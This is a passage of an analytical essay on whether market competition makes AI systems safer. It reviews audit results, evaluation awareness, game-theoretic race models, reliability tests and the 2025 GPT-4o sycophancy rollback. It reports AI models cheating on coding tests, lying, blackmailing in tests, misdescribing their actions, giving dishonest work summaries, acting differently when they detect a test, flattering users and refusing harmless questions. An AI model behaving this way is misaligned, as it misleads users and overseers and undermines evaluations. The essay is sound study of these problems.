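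In the first round of results, Anthropic scored models from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 3 from early 2024 scored nearly 0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 scored about 0.007. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger round of 181 scenarios, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it. The scores depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often any of them misbehaves in ordinary use.

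Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the same period in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was cheating on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Simple remedies then worked better than he had expected. Anthropic added examples of good behaviour and some new training tasks, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards its models almost completely stopped doing things like blackmailing people in tests. This supports Hanson's premise about control, at least for these faults. But researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce, and Leike warns that many current methods won't work in the same way once they can't.

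The improvement is real, but it is less clear that competition caused it. xAI was competing in the same market over the same months, and Rinehart himself calls it "a different story altogether", so competition can't be enough on its own. Anthropic also had other motives. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company's founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. Anthropic gave Petri away and later handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, saying it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. A company that treated the tool purely as a competitive advantage would probably have kept it.

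Some of the improvement was also in preventing harms that the customer wanted help with, such as making a dangerous drug. Developers may make their chatbots refuse such requests because they fear the law or bad publicity, or because their staff care, but pressure from the customers making the requests favors answering them.

In April 2026, Rinehart acknowledged that the trend might not last as models became more capable. It has continued unevenly in later Claude models. The table's comparison for Mythos Preview comes from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on that model.

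| Model | Date | Result on Anthropic's automated audit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Leike |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Better than Sonnet 4.5 | Leike |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Improved on essentially all safety measures | *Automated Behavioral Audit* |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
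| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Best Claude model so far | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

Some faults that directly annoy customers have become much rarer. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its programming work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the new model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads, succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against the new model in coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

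Results from the September models suggest that commercial pressure may improve some kinds of behaviour more than others. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task, both of which frustrate paying customers. But it helped with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and was more willing to follow a business's instructions to tell users something it knew to be false, if it judged the lie fairly harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a similar split. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. This is what one would expect if developers listened mainly to customers, who complain about needless refusals. However, two models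 from one company are weak evidence, and the pattern isn't perfect, since Opus 5.5 was also more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Audit scores can also improve because models have learned to recognise an audit. Anthropic examines its models' internal workings for signs that they know they are being tested and act differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the share of audit transcripts with such signs rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. An outside test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But in one scenario, adding a sentence that described the task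 as a test of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

Some evidence points the other way. When Anthropic made its Petri scenarios more realistic, Claude models said they were in a test about half as often, yet most models misbehaved about as much as before. Leike likewise judged that awareness of tests had a minor effect compared with the progress during 2025. Both findings date from January 2026, before the models that concern cheema and peralice. By September, after several incidents in which Claude models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that it was still challenging to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very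 low" to "low".

Competition has probably made AI tools more reliable for their buyers. The audits provide less evidence about how models behave when they treat an interaction as real use rather than a test, and Hanson's visibility premise covers that behaviour too.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can improve safety through what it calls a race to the top, in which one developer's safety practice presses the others to match it. According to the company, a developer has to be competitive, or even lead the industry, while still doing things safely. If it does both, it exerts a "gravitational pull" that gives its rivals an incentive to do the same. The pull comes from regulation, from where talented people want to work and "even sometimes, the views of customers". Buyers are thus a minor part of the mechanism, and a race to the top could succeed without much market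 discipline.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition improves some things. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, the others are under pressure to find one quickly. But he distinguishes pressure to be safer from a guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. A race to the top improves only the developers that choose to join it. Adler's example is the safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will test for severe dangers and respond to them. Anthropic often cites its own framework as a sign that the race works, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months after Anthropic did. By contrast, the promises to cover copyright claims spread through the industry in about three months, presumably because customers cared more about lawsuits than about frameworks.

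This objection is more serious when the harm falls on people other than the developer's customers. Customers who get bad travel advice from a slow developer's chatbot can leave, and the careful developers gain business. But if the slow developer's model helps somebody make a weapon, its competitors' good practices don't help the victims. Adler therefore wants rules that raise the minimum standard for everyone alongside the race. As far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race is sufficient. The company has supported some rules of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

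The leaders can also slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to delay models that might be dangerous, which no longer binds it when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) presents this as a conflict between the company's early ideals and the pressure to make money and beat its rivals. The decision can be defended, since a careful developer that falls far behind loses its influence over the others. But if the leading developer will wait only when it is well ahead, its caution depends on how fast its competitors are moving.

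## When competition rewards early release

A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the trade-offs that competition makes harder. The problem can arise even when a person reads every answer a chat assistant gives, and even when both companies would rather be careful.

### A game with two developers

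Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a new writing assistant. Each can test it for another three months or release it now. Whoever releases first gains customers while the other is still testing. The table shows their hypothetical profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A releases now** | 70, 20 | 35, 35 |

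If B tests, A earns 70 by releasing now and 50 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 35 by doing the same and 20 by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release now and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or wrong about the risks.

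Buyers can change the outcome if they punish untested products heavily enough. Suppose releasing early costs a developer another 25 in lost future sales. If its rival tests, the developer then earns 45 from releasing early instead of 70, which is less than the 50 from testing. If its rival also releases early, the developer earns 10, which is less than the 20 from testing. Both developers therefore test. But if buyers notice the difference only half the time, the expected loss is 12.5, and both go back to releasing early. The expected loss has to be more than 20 for testing to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

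Suppose instead that the developers face the same choice every quarter, and each tests for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks this pattern by releasing early earns 70 once and 35 in every later quarter, instead of 50 every quarter. Releasing early doesn't pay if next quarter's profit counts for at least 57% as much as this quarter's, which is true of most companies that expect to survive. However, this deterrent works only if each developer can tell whether the other tested. Release dates are public, but the thoroughness of testing is much harder for a competitor to see.

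### When firms race and when they wait

The game assumes that releasing early is advantageous. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when it is. In their model, two firms have each developed an AI system without knowing whether it is safe. Each can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it.

A safe system earns a profit. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period when it is released, and its maker pays for part of the damage. Release reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. Testing never finds a fault in a safe system but may miss one in an unsafe system. The two firms' systems may share faults because developers use similar methods. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

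Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe and that testing catches every fault. A safe system earns 100 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 500. The systems' faults are partly related, so there is a 72% chance that both are safe. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 20 in that period (80% of 100, minus 20% of 500). If both firms wait, each expects to earn 44 over the two periods. If both release early, they share the first-period loss and each expects to earn 34.

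What happens depends on how much of the market the first firm can keep:

| Share kept by a firm that releases first | It expects to earn | Its rival, who waited, expects to earn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.2 | 36.8 | Both wait |
| 70% | 38.4 | 29.6 | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects |
| 80% | 45.6 | 22.4 | Both release |

At 80%, the firms, like the two developers with their writing assistants, both release early although they would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 70%, neither firm wants to go first, but each would release if it thought the other was about to, so fear of missing out drives the race. A believable promise to wait would stop the race at 70% but not at 80%, where each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

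Shared faults make a race more likely. If the two systems' faults were unrelated, the chance that both are safe would fall from 72% to 64%. Each firm would then be less likely to face a competitor in the second period, so a head start would be worth less. In the example, keeping 80% of the market would then not quite justify releasing early if the rival waits.

Shared faults can also discourage early release when testing is poor, because a firm can learn from its rival's release about faults that its own tests might miss. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe system is 25%, tests catch three faults in four, both systems are safe or unsafe together, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. If both wait, each expects to earn about 10. If one releases early, it expects to lose 5, while the other waits and expects to earn 30. Their combined expected earnings would rise from about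 20 to 25, but neither firm volunteers to go first.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but their benchmark is the firms' joint profits. A disaster may harm the public far more than it harms the firm. If that harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, the public is better off when neither firm releases early.

Competition doesn't affect release timing when the risk is very low or very high. If an early release is profitable from the first day, both firms release early, as they would have agreed to do anyway. If the danger is great enough, both hold back whether or not they compete. Between these extremes, as risk rises, firms first race and then wait too long. In the version of the model where an unsafe system costs its maker exactly what a safe one earns in a period, both problems disappear once the chance of an unsafe system exceeds about 73%.

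The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system without further damage. That is plausible for a system that runs on the developer's own servers, such as a chat assistant, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded. The model also leaves out how much firms spend on making their systems safer, which is the main decision in Tsoy's model.

### More competitors

The idea that extra competitors can make an AI race more dangerous goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

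Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Let n be the number of teams, and let μ be the highest possible capability, so that a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Let e measure how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

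s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams choose full safety, but with five the chance of disaster is still 60%.

However, adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill matters a lot (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

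*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, from the University of Chicago, that adds a budget. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

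When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in an article by her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and is otherwise worth 200 to the winner and nothing to the rest. The winner expects to lose 10 (30% of 200, minus 70% of 100), while each of the others expects to lose 70. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let another firm do so.

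Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but if there are more, it raises the risk. The researchers therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too.

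This is a serious challenge to the claim that competition makes AI safe, but it applies to races where the prize for coming first is far larger than ordinary sales and customers can't leave a careless firm along the way. It also depends on a fixed pool of resources. Real newcomers often bring their own investors, so an extra firm may add resources as well as divide them. The conflict between speed and safety is weaker when customers pay for safety, as they do when they choose a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files.

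### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

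The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. But winners, including tied ones, could lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90% version, where a player who chose it every round and won had only a 10% chance of keeping the winnings.

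The opponent's last move mattered more. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the researchers accounted for.

The findings about opponents and falling behind came from analyses that the researchers had not planned, so they need confirming. Every participant also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Its rewards differ from those in the two-developer game too, because two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. The results still provide some evidence that careless behaviour can spread from one competitor to another, but they provide little evidence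 about market discipline because the game had no customers.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some developers have written this kind of response into their policies. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to loosen its pledge on dangerous models follows similar reasoning.

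Such clauses can be reasonably defended. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people write computer viruses, a developer prevents less harm by holding back a similar one, and still loses sales. But the clauses also make each developer's standard depend partly on its least careful serious competitor. If several developers have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. Neither revision proves that competition made the company less careful in practice, because a company can keep a safeguard that its policy no longer requires.

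### The calls for a joint slowdown

In September 2026, AI developers described competition as a problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

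Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that they needed ever better models to justify their valuations.

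Companies might nevertheless slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research makes them grow by 5%. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. But a shared interest in slowing down doesn't guarantee that they will. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Perpetual racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

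Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their model, teams usually took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities. The results differ because their teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a competitor is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. The second setup seems closer to how AI companies operate.

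One of the September promises addresses this problem. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could give each company some assurance about what the other was doing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. The principles listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include outside auditing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

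Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing products, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so these releases don't show that the calls were insincere, but they would have made a slowdown hard for customers to notice.

### Do the calls serve the incumbents?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

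In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that developers must keep spending on better models just to retain them. He says the companies would love to stop, but an agreement not to compete would break antitrust law, and Chinese developers would continue anyway. He sees alarm about superintelligent AI as a way for the American companies to ask the government for protection from one another and from China.

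The two-developer game shows why it is hard to tell whether he is right. Moving from "both release" to "both test" raises each developer's profit from 35 to 50, so two greedy developers would want a binding agreement just as much as two frightened ones. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly argue that firms may ask for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer's profit from an agreement is therefore weak evidence against it.

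Martin reports that AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. This is some evidence against Doctorow, because investors who expected protected profits should have been pleased. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares yet, and a slowdown could hurt their suppliers even if it helped the two companies. The terms of an agreement would be more informative, because rules that bind only the most advanced developers would burden the incumbents, whereas rules that are expensive for any newcomer to meet would protect them.

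### Which assumptions matter most

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) acknowledges that companies are less likely to cut safety if being first brings no lasting advantage, and cites research suggesting that latecomers often do better. Choi and colleagues expect early developers to keep an advantage, because their users supply data for improving the product and find it hard to switch. But when Doctorow asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, all of them said they could switch with a click. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI on revenue, despite OpenAI's early start with ChatGPT.

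Easy switching has mixed effects on safety. It makes a head start less valuable, since customers attracted by an early release can leave again, and it lets them punish the developer of a bad product. But a developer that pauses for testing can also lose customers immediately. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers react more strongly to faults or to new features.

A developer can also gain an advantage by using a better model to build the next one faster, even if it never sells the model. Easy switching by customers doesn't weaken this advantage, so the Chicago model is more relevant to the race between research teams than to the market for chat assistants.

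The other important assumption is how safety affects sales. In Tsoy's model, being safer wins customers and being first brings no extra benefit, whereas the race models reward speed and treat safety mainly as a disadvantage. Most AI tools fall in between. A developer gains little by rushing out a coding assistant whose faults programmers will discover within a week, but it can gain much more by skipping tests for faults that customers are unlikely to notice.

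## What buyers can see and what they reward

The faults customers notice depend partly on the kind of product they are buying. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can check before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they learn only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after using them.

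Car repair is the usual example. A mechanic says the gearbox needs replacing and replaces it. The car runs, but the owner still doesn't know whether a €50 part would have fixed it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after they pay, because they may have paid for work that nobody did or that they didn't need.

Most products have qualities of more than one kind. The travel company can compare prices before it buys an AI to draft replies, so price is a search quality. Accuracy is an experience quality, because the clerks check the drafts against the hotels' terms and know within a week how often the drafts are wrong.

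The agent has experience qualities too. If it books a hotel for the wrong month, the company finds out when the traveller arrives. But much of its work resembles the mechanic's, because it decides what the traveller needs, supplies it and reports what it did. The company sees a booking and a line in a log, and can't tell whether a cheaper room was available or whether the agent invented a rival offer to get a discount. Replacing the tool with the agent therefore turns part of an experience good into a credence good, even if the underlying model is the same.

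How much stays hidden depends on the cost of checking. Suppose the company makes 1,000 bookings a month at €200 each, and the agent overpays by 3%, or €6 per booking. A clerk needs 20 minutes, or €8 of wages, to search the market again for one booking, so checking every booking would cost more than it could save. Checking 50 bookings would cost €400 and would probably reveal the pattern of overpayment, which costs the company €6,000 a month. Buyers can therefore uncover some hidden faults fairly cheaply, but only if they are suspicious enough to check.

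### Why one buyer rarely sees a rare failure

Spot checks can catch a fault that affects every booking, but not one that strikes once in 100,000. Suppose that a system fails on each task with probability p, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

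(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 faultless tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 faultless tasks. A travel company that handles 100 requests a day would need more than eight years to complete that many.

It won't have eight years, because each new model restarts the count. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A company that switches models every two and a half months gives each one about 7,500 tasks, and a perfect record on those tasks only rules out failure rates above about 1 in 2,500.

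Comparing suppliers is also difficult. If one supplier's agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and another's fails once in 1,000, and the company tries each on 1,000 tasks, the worse agent has a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. In a third of such trials neither agent fails, and the company will probably choose the cheaper one.

Rare failures matter if they are expensive enough. Suppose the agent saves the company €5 per request, but once in 100,000 requests it destroys the booking records, at a cost of €1 million. These failures cost an average of €10 per request, so the agent loses money on average. Yet the company has a 69% chance of avoiding the disaster in its first year, in which case its accounts will show savings of €182,500. In Shapiro's reputation formula, such a low chance of discovery means that a seller would need a very large safety premium to stay careful.

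### Pooling many customers' experience

Buyers can learn about rare failures from each other's experience. If 1,000 companies each send the same agent 100 requests a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will happen about once a day. The developer can learn of it from complaints, and so can a reviewer who collects reports from customers. An insurer with many clients can compare claims across systems and charge more to cover the worse ones. People learn about the safety of cars in much the same way.

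Combining companies' complaints helps with failures that somebody recognises, but even 1,000 companies' complaints won't help if none of them knows that it is overpaying for rooms. Someone would have to combine the prices they paid instead, and the companies may prefer to keep those private. The developer usually knows the most about its own product, so it can fix faults early, but it has little reason to publish an embarrassing failure rate.

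Pooled records are also a reliable guide only if the future resembles the past. Customers of one developer often run the same model, so a new situation, such as a large hotel chain redesigning its cancellation page, could cause the same error for all of them on the same morning, even after millions of successes.

Even when a rare failure becomes public, customers may not switch to a safer competitor. A developer can easily show that its model solves a problem its rival's model couldn't, but it is much harder to show that its agent would not have destroyed the records, because the rival's agent almost never does either. Customers may instead become warier of all agents, which hurts careful developers as well as careless ones. Akerlof described the same problem in markets where buyers judge goods by their average quality.

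### Reliability tests

Public tests let buyers draw on experience they did not have to gather. The usual tests measure how often a model gets a hard problem right, which is a better guide to its best performance than to its worst. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to measure the worst. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed and at least three out of four people had answered correctly. Each question has three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

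The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table shows some of the results. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

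| Model and effort | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3% | 35.3% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 are 6.6 percentage points apart on the single-try measure and 29.4 on the stricter one, so a buyer who saw only the single-try scores might think they were nearly equal. Part of Opus 5.5's shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions, which is annoying but less dangerous than a wrong answer. The two Sonnet rows show that a cheaper setting can be less safe. At low effort, Sonnet 5.5 used an average of about 30 reasoning tokens per answer instead of more than 6,000. A buyer would see the savings on the next bill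 but might take longer to notice the extra mistakes.

Some kinds of unreliability are easier for buyers to detect than others. Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because it failed the same few questions repeatedly. A company can find such a fault in a trial and avoid using the AI for that task. But across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Most of the better models' failures within a group also involved just one of the four questions, so success on one version of a request is weaker evidence than a buyer might hope that the AI will handle a slightly different version.

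These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models tend to get wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about pictures, which matter little to a company that mostly handles text messages. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly. The test covers only single answers given without tools, so it doesn't measure how errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps.

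### Safety ratings

Buyers who want to know about more than reliability can consult ratings of the developers. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks, and it organised the call for a six-month pause that Hanson opposed. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. America's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

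These grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The 37 indicators include whistleblower policies, company structure and plans for controlling far more powerful systems. A travel company might reasonably care most about the "current harms" category, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta despite their lower overall grades. Even that category covers military use as well as user privacy and safety test results.

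The grades may still help a buyer who can't inspect a model, if companies that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. Their effect on sales is harder to judge. Anthropic had the highest grade and the highest revenue, but the three developers with the best grades also sell the most capable models, so customers may be choosing them for capability.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help users choose suitable models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as measuring how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Both matter, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. The first version deliberately covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, and leaves deception, sycophancy and disclosure of personal data for later. Artificial Analysis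 chose those harms because its industry partners considered them the most concerning, so some businesses evidently care what a model might do for a malicious user. But a company whose employees never ask for anything malicious learns little from the index about whether a model will mislead them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results for 78 model releases, comes closer to what the buyer of an agent needs. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. All such results are somewhat uncertain, because an AI system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

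### The chatbot that flattered its users

Better information makes products safer only if buyers prefer the safer product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in trials, but it turned out to be too flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by having them answer questions, scoring the answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. The company thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding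 flattery back.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. They soon complained that the model had become "overly obsequious", as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* puts it. OpenAI found that, besides flattering them, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500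 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Defenders of market discipline can point out that OpenAI withdrew a faulty product within days because customers objected, faster than most carmakers could replace a defective model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over it even when trial users were happy. Pooling users' experience helped too, since the public took three days to notice a problem that a small trial had missed.

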